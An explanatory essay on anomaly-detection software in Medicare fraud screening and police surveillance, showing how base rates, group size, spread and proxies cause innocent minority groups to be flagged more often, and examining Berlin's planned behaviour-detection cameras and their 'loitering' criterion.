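# Anomaly detection, bias and surveillance: who gets flagged when software defines what is normal

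## What does an anomaly detector compute, and what does it take as normal?

Anomaly detection is the search for records, events or people that depart from a pattern someone has chosen to treat as normal. Banks run it on card payments, companies on their computer networks, governments on medical and benefit claims, and security agencies on communications data. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) traces the statistics behind it to Bernoulli in 1777. For the next two centuries, statisticians mostly wanted to discard odd values or keep them from distorting an estimate. Researchers began to look for odd values for their own sake only at the end of the 1980s, when they started trying to detect intruders in computer systems.

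A flag is a signal that a case deserves human attention. A recent example comes from Medicare, the US health programme for elderly and disabled people. In 2023 and 2024, fifteen medical equipment suppliers allegedly billed it for more than $4 billion of urinary catheters that nobody needed or received. The people behind the scheme had bought companies that already had the right to bill Medicare, and the claims then arrived in a sudden burst. GAO's *Medicare* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, looks for such billing spikes. CMS suspended payments to all fifteen and says it stopped over 99 per cent of the money.

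A spike is a jump in volume, which doesn't establish whether the catheters ever reached a patient. People have to determine that through interviews, site visits and medical records.

### Rare, improper, wrongful

Three meanings of "abnormal" matter here: rare, contrary to a social norm, and wrongful, in the sense of breaching a law or a duty. A case can easily fit one meaning without fitting the others. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cancer patients who survive for a very long time, who are rare but whom nobody would want to correct. Sleeping on a station bench offends some people's sense of what a station is for, yet it may be both common and legal. Billing for a more expensive service than the patient received is wrongful, but it could be routine in a poorly supervised area of medicine.

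An anomaly detector computes how rare a case is, but the institution running it is looking for wrongdoing. Using rarity to find wrongdoing relies on the factual assumption that wrongdoers are concentrated among the rare cases in this population, measured in this way. That assumption looks safe for fifteen suppliers billing $4 billion, but it may be false for a benefit claimant with an odd rent payment, and the calculation would not reveal that.

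Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, argue that people's idea of the normal blends what is average with what is ideal. Cowles and Knobe, in *The Average Isn't Normal*, add that most people don't mean the plain average by the word, though that sense is familiar from science. An analyst who reads "abnormal" on a screen is therefore likely to take it as a criticism, when the software has only measured a distance. In *Governing others*, a study of intelligence and security agencies, Aradau and Blanke (2017) note that writers often use "anomaly" interchangeably with "abnormality" or "pathology", although the concepts differ.

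### Three kinds of system

Much of the software people call anomaly detection works in some other way. It helps to ask what a system's inputs and outputs are, and where its definition of normal comes from.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies the idea of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Records of a population, usually with no examples of wrongdoing | A score for how far a case departs from the baseline, the data or model that serves as the picture of normal | Whoever picks the records and the features; the bulk of the population does the rest |
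| Risk model | Past cases that carry a label, wrongdoing or not | A score for how closely a new case resembles past wrongdoing | The investigators and officials who labelled the past cases |
| Event list | Live data and a written list of behaviours to report | A match or no match | The people who wrote the list |

CMS's *Fraud Prevention System* (2014), a report to Congress, uses television purchases on credit cards to illustrate three types of fraud detection. A written rule flags a television bought in Florida on a Californian's card if no flights have been charged to it. An anomaly detector flags someone who buys more televisions in a day than 99 per cent of cardholders do. A risk model flags purchases of several out-of-state televisions if their days and pattern match those of earlier frauds. CMS lists a fourth type, network analysis, which links a provider to known offenders through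 a shared address or telephone number. Like the risk model, it starts from past findings.

Computer security has long had its own terms for the first two. Tampere University's *Analyse*, a course text, contrasts misuse detection, which searches for known malicious patterns, with anomaly detection, which characterises normal behaviour and raises an alert when something doesn't fit. Ruff and colleagues draw a strict boundary between anomaly detection and risk models. If every training example has a label and the examples represent both classes well, they write, the task is classification rather than anomaly detection in the proper sense. They also allow that a person may specify what counts as normal, as legislators do. An event list works that way, and an entry such as "loitering" reflects its author's view of how people should use a pavement.

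Real deployments mix all three. GAO's inventory of Medicare models includes spike detection, comparison with peers, predictive models built on historical fraud, and rules such as one that flags a provider who claims more than 24 hours of care in a single day. That rule needs no statistics, since such a day is impossible. Medicare's system runs about 250 models a day, according to FedScoop, a trade outlet, and it combines their alerts into one ranked list of providers. A flag can therefore mean that a doctor was unusual, resembled past offenders, or broke a written rule, and each calls for a different reply.

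### Why institutions use them

The first of two good reasons to want such software is volume. Medicare pays more than a billion claims a year from over 1.4 million providers, and GAO reports that trained reviewers generally read the medical records behind less than 1 per cent of them. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System 2.0* (2024), a privacy assessment, puts the daily load at 4.5 million claims. Someone has to decide which records to read, and choosing at random would waste most of the reviewers' time.

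The other reason is that fraud changes. Investigators told GAO that fraudsters switch to a different service once a scheme is discovered, and that a scheme caught in one region may turn up in another. A risk model trained on last year's fraud in orthotic braces may have no relevant examples when the fraud moves to catheters. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of the new scheme. The Tampere text makes the same case for detecting attacks on software flaws that nobody has yet catalogued, provided the attack shows up as an anomaly. The same condition applies to fraud, so a detector will miss a thief who stays within the normal range.

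It is harder to say how much money this saves. CMS estimates that it prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, but nearly nine-tenths of that is a projection of what suspended or removed providers would have collected, and the total includes cases that began with tip-offs rather than software. An earlier estimate is a reason for some caution about such totals. For fiscal 2013, CMS credited its system with $210.7 million in identified savings, but the figure fell to $54.2 million when it counted only the money it had kept or was likely to keep.

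### From features to a flag

The first step is to represent each case as a set of numbers, called features. For a medical supplier, these might be claims per day, average price and distance from its patients. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), a study of satellite ship-tracking data, describes each position report with six numbers: speed, course, heading, time since the last report, distance covered and bearing. The software can use only the information in these features. Ruff and colleagues warn that a feature with a wide range of values can dominate a distance calculation and hide the anomalies an analyst wanted to find.

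Ruff and colleagues define the baseline as a probability distribution, written p⁺, that describes normal behaviour. A case x is an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small cut-off, meaning that normal behaviour would seldom produce such a case. Outside a few settings, such as some laws of physics, nobody knows p⁺, so the software has to estimate it from records. Those records usually contain some undetected wrongdoing, which Ruff and colleagues call contamination. If enough people commit a fraud, it becomes part of what the software treats as normal. The stored baseline also goes out of date as honest people change their habits.

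The score measures how badly a case fits the baseline. The simplest version is the distance from a mean:

score(x) = |x − μ| / σ

Here μ is the average of the comparison population and σ is its standard deviation, the typical spread around that average. If suppliers submit 40 claims a day on average with a standard deviation of 10, a supplier with 90 claims scores 5. Using this formula to find anomalies assumes that the population forms a single cluster around the average. If it forms several, such as rural clinics and city hospitals, a case halfway between them can fall on the average and score 0 even though it is unlike any of the others.

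Density methods deal with that by looking at the neighbourhood. In a simplified form:

density(x) = 1 / (average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours)

score(x) = average density of those neighbours / density(x)

*Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2022) describes the best-known method of this family, the local outlier factor. A score near 1 means that the data around a case is about as dense as the data around its neighbours, and a score of 4 means that it is only a quarter as dense. The paper also describes a related method, the isolation forest, which splits the data repeatedly and treats cases as anomalous if they end up alone after only a few splits.

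Reconstruction methods suit bulky data such as video or ship tracks. An autoencoder, a kind of neural network, squeezes each case x into a short code and then rebuilds it as x̂. Training makes the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original across the whole data set, so the network becomes good at patterns that occur often. The score is the error that remains:

score(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the copy. The model reproduces common patterns almost exactly but distorts unfamiliar ones.

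The operator then sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. Setting it doesn't involve finding out whether anyone has done wrong. If the operator sets it so that 1 per cent of normal cases score above it, the system will flag about 1 per cent of normal cases, whether the population includes a thousand fraudsters or none. The same is true of CMS's own example, a provider who bills for more services in a day than 99 per cent of similar providers. Ruff and colleagues advise a stricter definition of normal where missing a case would do serious harm, and they note that this causes more false alarms.

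The last step is review. In Medicare, contractors triage the leads, interview patients, visit premises and read records. CMS officials say the agency has no authority to deny a claim based on analytics alone. This safeguard is only partial, because the agency can suspend a provider's payments during an investigation, and an honest clinic can run short of money long before it is cleared.

### Unusual compared with whom?

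None of the formulas determines which population to use, and that choice can change the result. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection*, Adam Hearn of Milliman, an actuarial firm that built a fraud tool for a CMS competition, gives the standard innocent explanation for a provider that looks anomalously expensive, which is that its patients are sicker. Such a provider stands out among all providers but may be unremarkable among those with equally sick patients.

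The choice of comparison group can also hide fraud. In 2012 Miami-Dade County had 662 active home health agencies, and CMS judged the county an extreme outlier on its indicators of fraud risk. An agency there would have had a much looser baseline if it were compared only with its neighbours than if it were compared with the whole country.

The ship-tracking study deals with the same problem at sea. A route that is normal for a trawler may be strange for a tanker, but a plain autoencoder trained on both learns to reconstruct both, so a cargo ship that moves like a fishing boat passes unnoticed. The researchers sorted tracks into 25 contexts, each a combination of vessel type and reported activity, and compared the plain autoencoder with four versions that use context. The simplest of these only gives each context its own threshold. Context significantly affected both the reconstruction error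 and which anomalies were detected, so the same track can be flagged under one comparison and not under another. The data have no labels for wrongdoing, so the study can show that the choice of comparison matters, but not that the flagged ships broke any law.

Narrower comparison groups also have a drawback, because each contains less data. The researchers excluded combinations of type and activity that were too rare to model, but a welfare office can't exclude claimants because they are unusual.

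Comparison also explains why anomalies are usually divided into three types. A point anomaly is odd compared with the data as a whole, like a single enormous purchase. A contextual anomaly has a value within the ordinary range that is odd for its time, place or surroundings. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but extraordinary in the Amazon. Formally, p⁺(x | t), the probability of x given the context t, replaces p⁺(x). A collective anomaly is a set of cases that are odd only together. *MSAD* (2025), a paper on choosing detectors for time series, defines it for such data as a sequence that repeats no typical earlier pattern. An example without a time series is several hospices that enrol in Medicare at one address under different suite numbers. Each enrolment looks ordinary, so an agency has to hold and link all of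 them to notice the set. Detecting the subtler kinds of anomaly therefore requires more records about everybody.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are wrongdoers. Its system flags 90 per cent of the wrongdoers and 2 per cent of the innocent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
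| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of people screened who are wrongdoers, is 0.1 per cent. The flag rate, the share of a group that the system flags, is 2.1 per cent for the whole population. The false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags, is 2 per cent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 2,088, or about 4 per cent, so the system flags about 22 innocent people for each wrongdoer it flags.

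People often confuse the last two measures, so a buyer who hears a vendor quote a 2 per cent false positive rate may think that 98 flags in 100 are right. Better detection barely improves precision, which would stay under 5 per cent even if the system caught all 100 wrongdoers. The base rate matters much more. With 1,000 wrongdoers in the same population and the original error rates, precision rises to about 31 per cent. The same system can therefore work tolerably on a pool of suspects and badly on the general public.

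A list with a precision of 4 per cent can still be useful, because a person on it is about 43 times as likely to be a wrongdoer as a person drawn at random. Having a clerk look at each file for two minutes may be a sensible use of the clerk's time. The 1,998 people wrongly flagged are a much more serious concern if the next step is a frozen payment or a police stop.

The table also doesn't show who the 1,998 wrongly flagged people are. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as ethnicity, sex or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. If one such group makes up a tenth of the innocent population, and the false positive rate is 6.5 per cent inside it and 1.5 per cent outside, the wrong flags still add up to 1,998 and every figure in the table stays the same. Yet an innocent member of the group is more than four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent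 person outside it. Deleting the trait from the data may not prevent this, because other features can act as proxies, which look neutral but carry information about the trait. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity, and part-time hours for sex. Yuan and Wu regard this risk as particular to anomaly detection, because members of a minority also tend to lie far from the majority in the data.

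## Why are small groups flagged more often when they have done nothing wrong?

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people for fraud, 9,500 from a majority group and 500 from a minority. Fraud runs at 1 per cent in both groups. The agency's anomaly detector looks at one feature, the hour at which people send in their claims, which has no connection with fraud. On a convenient scale, the majority's values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The minority's curve has the same width but its mean is 1.5, perhaps because more of its members work late shifts. The detector flags everyone whose value lies more than 2.6 from the overall mean:

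overall mean = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075

flag if x > 2.675 or x < −2.525

A majority member has a 0.37 per cent chance of falling above the upper limit and a 0.58 per cent chance of falling below the lower one, or 0.95 per cent in all. For the minority, the upper limit is only 1.175 standard deviations above the group's mean, and 12 per cent of the group lies beyond it. Almost none of the group falls below the lower limit, because it is so far from the group's mean.

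| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Fraudsters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Flags | about 90 | about 60 | about 150 |
| Flag rate | 0.95% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Fraudsters among the flags | about 0.9 | about 0.6 | about 1.5 |
| Precision | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The minority makes up 5 per cent of the population but accounts for 40 per cent of the flags. The detector is nearly 13 times as likely to flag an innocent member of the minority as an innocent member of the majority, although nobody wrote a rule about the minority and the detector had no record of who belonged to it.

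Precision is the same in both groups, so an auditor who checks only whether flags are equally accurate will find nothing wrong. But precision is also no higher than the base rate, so the agency would do as well by selecting people at random, which would also treat the two groups alike.

Raising the threshold lowers the flag rate in both groups but increases the ratio between them. With a threshold of 3.1 instead of 2.6, the flag rate falls to 0.2 per cent in the majority and 4.7 per cent in the minority. The minority's rate is then about 24 times the majority's, and more than half of the flags fall on the minority. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reports the same pattern in US census data for a different kind of system, which raises an alert when a person matches a set number of attributes. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 attributes on average and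 Black women 1.49. With the alert set at three matches, the men's false alert rate was 70 per cent, 4 times the women's. At seven matches, the men's rate fell to 8 per cent but was 107 times the women's.

Those census figures also don't fit a simple explanation based on group size. Black women were a small group in the data, yet they had the fewest matches, well below white men's 2.74.

### Being few and being different

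In the worked example, the disparity arises only because the groups differ in both average and size. If each group had 5,000 members, the overall mean would be 0.75, halfway between the two group means, and the detector would flag 3.3 per cent of each group. If the minority still had 500 members but they filed at the same hours as everyone else, the detector would flag 0.93 per cent of each group. More generally, if every feature has the same distribution in both groups, any detector that uses only those features will on average flag both at the same rate, however small one group is.

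Group size matters because it determines whose habits the baseline describes. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) showed this with simulated data on two groups, described by two features. The groups started at equal size, and one was then made progressively smaller relative to the other. As the imbalance grew, the smaller group's anomaly scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's. The paper points out that an agency with a fixed number of investigators then also investigates the majority too little, because each wasted visit to a minority household takes the place of a visit elsewhere.

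An autoencoder produces the same result in a different way. It is trained to minimise the total reconstruction error over everybody. With groups of 9,500 and 500, the majority contributes 95 per cent of the terms in that total, so reconstructing the majority well reduces it most. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, illustrate the effect with two collections of handwritten digits that stand in for a larger and a smaller group. They had each of several detectors flag 1,200 items. One detector, MCM, placed 873 of its flags on the smaller group, and 27 per cent of those were correct, compared with 73 per cent of its flags on the larger group. FairSVDD, a detector designed to be fair, did about as badly, with 26 and 69 per cent correct. These records were digits rather than people, but the training total is calculated the same way whatever the records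 describe.

Detectors that compare each case with its nearest neighbours have no single centre, but Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, explain why they can also treat small groups unfairly. For example, a police force may be 75 per cent male, and the detector may use a measure of distance on which people of the same sex tend to look alike. If a man and a woman in the force are equally unusual, the man has plenty of other men close by. The woman's nearest neighbours include many men, who are further from her, so the data around her are thinner and her outlier score is higher. Deepak P and Abraham also describe the reverse case. If an analyst tunes the distance measure to ignore the difference between the main groups, a very small group may end up packed so closely together that the detector cannot pick out even its real outliers.

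*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) tested four detectors on simulated data: the local outlier factor, the isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD, which Shekhar and colleagues trained to equalise flag rates. None of the detectors used a person's group when scoring. The data described two groups of 1,000 people with the same rate of wrongdoing, either 5 or 10 per cent. Five of each person's fifteen features revealed their group, five revealed wrongdoing and five revealed neither. The researchers altered one group's data in one way at a time and ran all four detectors on the result.

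When Ding and colleagues removed up to 80 per cent of one group, the isolation forest flagged the remaining members far too often, because it takes few splits to isolate people in a thinly populated region. The autoencoder did the same to a lesser degree, and FairOD's results hardly changed. The local outlier factor instead flagged more innocent members of the larger group. It compares people with neighbours who are equally spread out, and the smaller group's wrongdoers became harder to tell from the people around them.

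That last result seems to contradict what Deepak P and Abraham found with the same detector. The results probably differ because the groups overlap to different degrees. In the simulation, the groups were far apart on the features that reveal group membership, so people's neighbours came mostly from their own group, whereas the woman in the police records has neighbours of both sexes.

Ding and colleagues also tested a difference in averages by shifting one group's values on the features linked to wrongdoing. The shift had no effect on the detectors, provided the groups were already well separated on other features. A flexible detector can classify a second cluster of people as normal too if the cluster has enough members. The disparity in the worked example is therefore a weakness of detectors with one centre, and of more flexible ones when they have too little data on the minority to identify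 it as a cluster.

### Wider spread and poorer records

Groups can have the same average and still differ in how much their members vary. Suppose both groups in the example have mean 0, but the minority's standard deviation is 1.5. The detector now flags 0.93 per cent of the majority and 8.3 per cent of the minority. This gap doesn't depend on group size, so collecting more minority records won't close it. An analyst who checks whether the feature correlates with group membership will find a correlation of zero, because that correlation measures only the difference in averages.

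Ding and colleagues cite a dispute from 2011, when Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block users with uncommon names on the theory that such names were probably fake. African first names vary a great deal, so a rule against rare names could affect people with African names more than others.

In their simulation, the detectors worked well despite a wider spread when wrongdoers resembled one another, as members of a fraud ring might. When wrongdoers were scattered, all four detectors treated the group with the wider spread unfairly and became less accurate overall, because that group's honest but unusual members resembled the wrongdoers. An agency usually can't know in advance which situation it faces.

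Measurement error can raise a group's flag rate just as real variety does. If the minority's true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the agency's records add random errors with a variance of 1.25, the recorded standard deviation is √(1 + 1.25) = 1.5, and the flag rate is again 8.3 per cent. Ding and colleagues mention surveys, cameras and laboratory tests that work less well for some groups as possible sources of such error. Missing data can be worse than noisy data. If the software fills blank income fields with zero, the detector will process someone whose employer reports late as having no income.

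### What deleting the trait achieves

A detector can flag a small group more often even if it doesn't use ethnicity or sex, although institutions often answer complaints of this kind by saying that their software doesn't use those traits. The detector in the example had no column for group membership, and the disparity appeared anyway. Deleting the trait does remove one source of disparity. If the agency had included group membership as a column of zeros and ones, and rescaled it to standard deviations like its other features, every minority member would have been 4.4 standard deviations from the mean on that column alone.

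| Cause | What happens when the agency deletes the trait |
|---|---|
| Group size | Still matters wherever a remaining feature differs between the groups |
| Different average | Remains, because the feature remains |
| Wider spread | Remains, and a check for correlation can miss it |
| Poorer or missing data | Remains, and is harder to find if nobody can compare error rates by group |
| Proxies | Remain, and carry the other differences into the score |

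Shekhar and colleagues tested this on six data sets: census incomes, credit records, tweets, internet advertisements and two artificial sets. In each set, the larger group outnumbered the smaller by four to one. Their ordinary autoencoder was not given the protected trait but still flagged the groups unequally. On a scale where 1 means equal flag rates, FairOD scored close to 1, about nine times the ordinary autoencoder's average.

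Proxies can reveal a lot about a protected trait even after it is deleted from a file. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to guess a person's protected trait from everything else in the file. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a census data set called Adult, the score was 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status. In two other data sets, it was just under 0.7 for race. Deleting the trait therefore removes almost no information from a file like Adult. It removes more from files like the other two, but it still doesn't give the groups the equal distributions that would guarantee equal flag rates.

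### Combinations of traits, and disability

An audit that compares men with women, and then married with unmarried people, can miss a disparity that appears only when the traits combine. Davidson and Ravi, in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (2020), give an example with eight people. A detector flags two married men and two unmarried women, and passes two unmarried men and two married women. Half of the outliers are men and half are married, as in the whole group, even though the detector has flagged every married man and every unmarried woman.

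Their test looks for such patterns automatically. It searches a detector's finished output for a set of protected traits such that each outlier has at least one of them, but few of the people who passed have any. In one version, the set must cover every outlier and no more people who passed than there are outliers. If such a set exists, at least half the people it covers are outliers. The search may need to examine a huge number of combinations, and Davidson and Ravi proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They see this as an advantage, because a detector's designer can't easily arrange to pass the test.

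They applied it to the output of five classic detectors on census data, using 36 trait values that covered education, marital status, family relationship, race and sex. No detector failed the strictest version of the test, which a detector fails only if the traits cover every outlier and nobody else. On two graded versions, a graph-based and a depth-based detector were the fairest and a distance-based one was the least fair. The scores rank the detectors but don't give flag rates, so they can't show how much worse off any group was. All eight other data sets failed the looser test, but these include glass samples and network traffic, with ordinary categories in place of protected traits, so they are mainly useful for testing the search's speed.

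Davidson and Ravi reported a more troubling result five years later in *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms’ Outputs* (2025). Using 50,000 celebrity photographs labelled with forty attributes, they compared an ordinary detector with a version trained to be fair on each attribute separately, which Davidson had earlier co-written. The fair version met its target on single attributes, but it treated more combinations of attributes unfairly. The share of pairs with an unfair outcome rose from 39 per cent with the ordinary detector to 48 per cent with the fair version, and the share of combinations of three rose from 49 to 64 per cent. The most extreme cases included Black men, Asian men and Hispanic men. Many of the attributes, such as glasses and goatees, have no legal protection, so the percentages don't measure discrimination in the legal sense. They do show that making a detector fair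 on each attribute separately can make it less fair to people who have several of them.

Disability is probably the hardest case for any approach based on labels. A deaf person may make no telephone calls, a wheelchair user may take a long way round to avoid stairs, and someone with a chronic illness may visit a pharmacy every week. Each is unusual on a different feature, and people with the same diagnosis may be unusual in opposite directions. Suppose half of a small group has a mean of 1.5 on the feature in the worked example and the other half −1.5. The group's average is 0, the same as the majority's, so comparing averages under the label "disabled" would show no difference, even though a detector centred on 0 flags 13.6 per cent of the group.

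When Ding and colleagues split one group into more and more small clusters, the local outlier factor flagged more of its members, and past a certain point it flagged nobody from the other group. The autoencoder also did badly, and even FairOD wrongly flagged more of the fragmented group. The isolation forest did better because it can find wrongdoers by splitting on the few features that matter. The paper gives the labels "Asian" and "Hispanic" as examples of natural mixtures, but the argument applies at least as strongly to disability. None of these experiments grouped people by disability, so the effect there is inferred from the mechanism and its size has not been measured.

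Finer labels would help only up to a point. They produce smaller groups, and a person with a rare condition may be the only one in theirs. Shekhar and colleagues chose not to split their data by every combination of traits because the resulting groups may be too small for stable training.

### Too few records, or the wrong labels?

Ceccon and colleagues think researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation. They worked with classifiers, which learn from labelled examples as risk models do, on seven data sets covering income, reoffending, crime, employment, credit and two kinds of medical image. They removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group from the training data and tested the models on unaltered data. In a separate experiment, they kept the group but changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, as a biased official might. They then looked at people whose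 true outcome was favourable and measured the gap between groups in the share the model correctly identified.

| Data and groups | Gap with no change | 80% of the group removed | All of the group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
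| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the income predictions, mislabelling a fifth of the favourable cases did as much damage as leaving women out of the training data. Label bias did the most harm where proxies were strong, because a model can learn to score a group lower only if it can identify the group. In six of eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels wrong, the gap was slightly smaller when the researchers left the disadvantaged group out entirely, though most of the differences were within the noise. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups to test a system before using them to train it.

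This is good evidence about risk models, which include many fraud systems, but I would be cautious about extending it to anomaly detectors. A risk model learns how features relate to an outcome, whereas an anomaly detector learns which combinations of features are common. If late filing predicts fraud equally well in both groups, a risk model can learn that relation from the majority's records, so leaving out the minority's records makes little difference.

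The detector flags records that have few similar records in the baseline, so it flags members of a group more often when the baseline contains few of them. In the worked example, cutting the minority from half of the baseline to 5 per cent raises its flag rate from 3.3 to 12 per cent. Removing it completely raises the rate only slightly more, to 13.6 per cent.

Label bias, however, should matter less, because, as Ding and colleagues note, biased historical labels can't affect a detector that trains without labels. The same bias can still enter through features. A detector that counts past arrests, for example, takes in any bias in who was arrested. The finding about proxies carries over most directly, since both kinds of system can only treat groups differently through features that distinguish them. Ding and colleagues' experiments partly support the sceptics, because shrinking a group hurt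 it under two detectors, hurt the other group under a third and made little difference under the fourth.

### When a higher flag rate reflects more wrongdoing

Sometimes one group really does commit more of a particular offence, and a good detector should then flag it more often. The difficulty is that a flag rate mixes three quantities:

flag rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the group's base rate, d is the share of its wrongdoers whom the system flags, and f is its false positive rate. In the worked example, b is 1 per cent and both d and f are 12 per cent, which gives a flag rate of 12 per cent. The flag rate is the same for a group in which 12.4 per cent of people commit fraud, if the system catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent, so someone who sees only the flags can't tell the two groups apart.

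A group's flag rate closely reflects its rate of offending only when false positives are very rare. Suppose 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another commit fraud, and the system flags 90 per cent of fraudsters in both. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the overall flag rates are 1.9 and 1.0 per cent, close to the true ratio of two to one. With a false positive rate of 2 per cent, they are 3.8 and 2.9 per cent, and most of the people flagged in both groups are innocent. If only 1 or 2 per cent of a group commit fraud and 12 per cent are flagged, most of those flags must be false positives.

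Investigating the people flagged reveals the system's precision, the proportion of them who did something wrong, but not how much wrongdoing it missed. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector flags two groups at the same rate and does better than chance, its precision must exceed the base rate, the proportion of wrongdoers in the population, in at least one group. Doing better than chance means that overall precision is higher than the overall base rate, and when the flag rates are equal, both overall figures are averages of the two groups' figures, weighted by group size. Anyone who assumes that fraud is as common in the population as among the people flagged will therefore overestimate it for that group, and the error can feed back into the system if the flags are later used as training data.

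A random sample avoids the problem because it includes people the system did not flag. If investigators checked 100 randomly chosen people from each of the two groups with a 12 per cent flag rate, they would find about one fraudster in the first group and about twelve in the second.

Even when groups are proven to offend at different rates, researchers disagree about whether they should be flagged at different rates. Ding and colleagues argue that unequal flag rates can be appropriate where there is evidence that base rates differ, and they would compare the ratio of flag rates with the ratio of base rates. Deepak P and Abraham want each group's share of the flags to match its share of the population regardless. They draw on luck egalitarianism, the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of things they didn't choose. Nobody chooses an ethnicity, and an innocent person who is investigated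 because others in the same group offend more is worse off because of something they had no part in. Where offending does differ, equal flag rates lead investigators to pass over some stronger leads in one group and pursue weaker ones in the other.

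## How do ideas of proper conduct get into the definition of abnormal?

In the late-filing example, the disparity came from arithmetic alone. Nobody had said that people ought to file their claims during office hours. Many working systems, however, do contain an idea of how people should behave. It can enter through a written list of events to report, a template that a manufacturer builds into a machine, the labels in a research dataset, or the judgements a general-purpose model learns from its training text.

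### Lingering without a reason

In December 2025 Berlin's parliament changed the police law to allow behaviour detection, in which software analyses video for actions or movements without identifying the person. Police may use it at crime hotspots and around guarded buildings, and they opened a separate tender for each use in February 2026.

Polizei Berlin's *Leistungsverzeichnis* (2026), the specification for the guarded buildings, lists events to be detected. Most are acts that few people would defend, such as climbing a fence, throwing a bottle or spraying graffiti. The list also includes prolonged photography, repeated appearances and what heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* translates as "loitering or walking around for no reason".

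Other entries in the specification are far more exact than the one for loitering. A bag counts as abandoned if it is larger than 30 centimetres and stays in the zone for at least 30 seconds. The loitering entry gives no duration and doesn't explain what would count as a reason. A camera can time how long a man stands outside the town hall, but it can't tell that his wife is inside collecting a document. The software would probably have to rely on a time limit chosen by someone at the police or the supplier. Any limit would flag people who stop often because walking hurts them, and people who have nowhere else to go.

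The entry on repeated appearances rules out biometric identification, so the software would presumably have to recognise a returning person some other way. Elsewhere, the specification requires it to classify people by features such as headgear, bags and colour. If it used these, someone who wears the same coat and headscarf every day would be easier to recognise than someone who changes clothes, and anyone who works nearby would reappear daily.

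The police also set a target of no more than 25 per cent for the average false alarm rate across all scenarios, but the specification doesn't define that rate. If it means the share of alarms that turn out to be wrong, precision would be 75 per cent, which would be very good for a system of this kind. If it means the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, 1,000 people pausing innocently outside the town hall would produce 250 alarms. The first reading seems more likely, but even then the limit applies only to the average. If nine scenarios each had a false alarm rate of 20 per cent, a tenth, most likely loitering, could reach 70 per cent and the system would still comply.

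During the test phase, operators mark the alarms they consider false, and the supplier can use these marks to retrain the software. An operator's view of who has good reason to stand somewhere can therefore become part of the next version of the software. The specification requires algorithms free of discrimination and leaves bidders to explain how they would achieve that.

It also requires a switch that an operator can turn on during demonstrations to stop the affected cameras from recording and suppress every alarm. Demonstrators linger and take photographs, and the law protects their right to do so. The police evidently saw that the list was unsuitable for a lawful assembly, but the switch doesn't protect a person who lingers alone from being flagged.

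### Who objected, and what changed

The police's main reason for the software is staffing. Guarding buildings takes around 400 fully trained officers, according to heise online, and police president Barbara Slowik says the force can't sustain this. GdP (2026), a police union, puts the figure at 400 to 500 officers a day. Staffing is a good argument for using software to monitor a fence at night, but a weaker one for the loitering entry, because an officer has to check every false alarm.

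The original plan was to put cameras at the town hall, the interior ministry's building and Berlin's parliament. Niklas Schrader, a member of parliament for the Left party, objected that cameras at parliament might deter citizens from approaching their representatives. The interior senator, Iris Spranger, had withdrawn parliament from the trial by the time of a hearing on 1 June, recorded in Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026). Martin Matz, a Social Democrat in the governing coalition, called the choice of that site an "Eselei" (a stupid mistake). The Jewish Museum replaced parliament on the list of sites. People may also have private reasons for visiting a museum or a town hall, but the members who objected to cameras at parliament were defending access to their own workplace.

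The city's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, wants a strict test of necessity and proportionality for any expansion. She warned in an interview with Kurz (2026), *„Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet“*, that people are losing the ability to use public space anonymously. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, complains that outsiders cannot tell what the police and manufacturers regard as undesirable. It asks whether running to catch a train, pausing for a long time at a corner or embracing someone would count.

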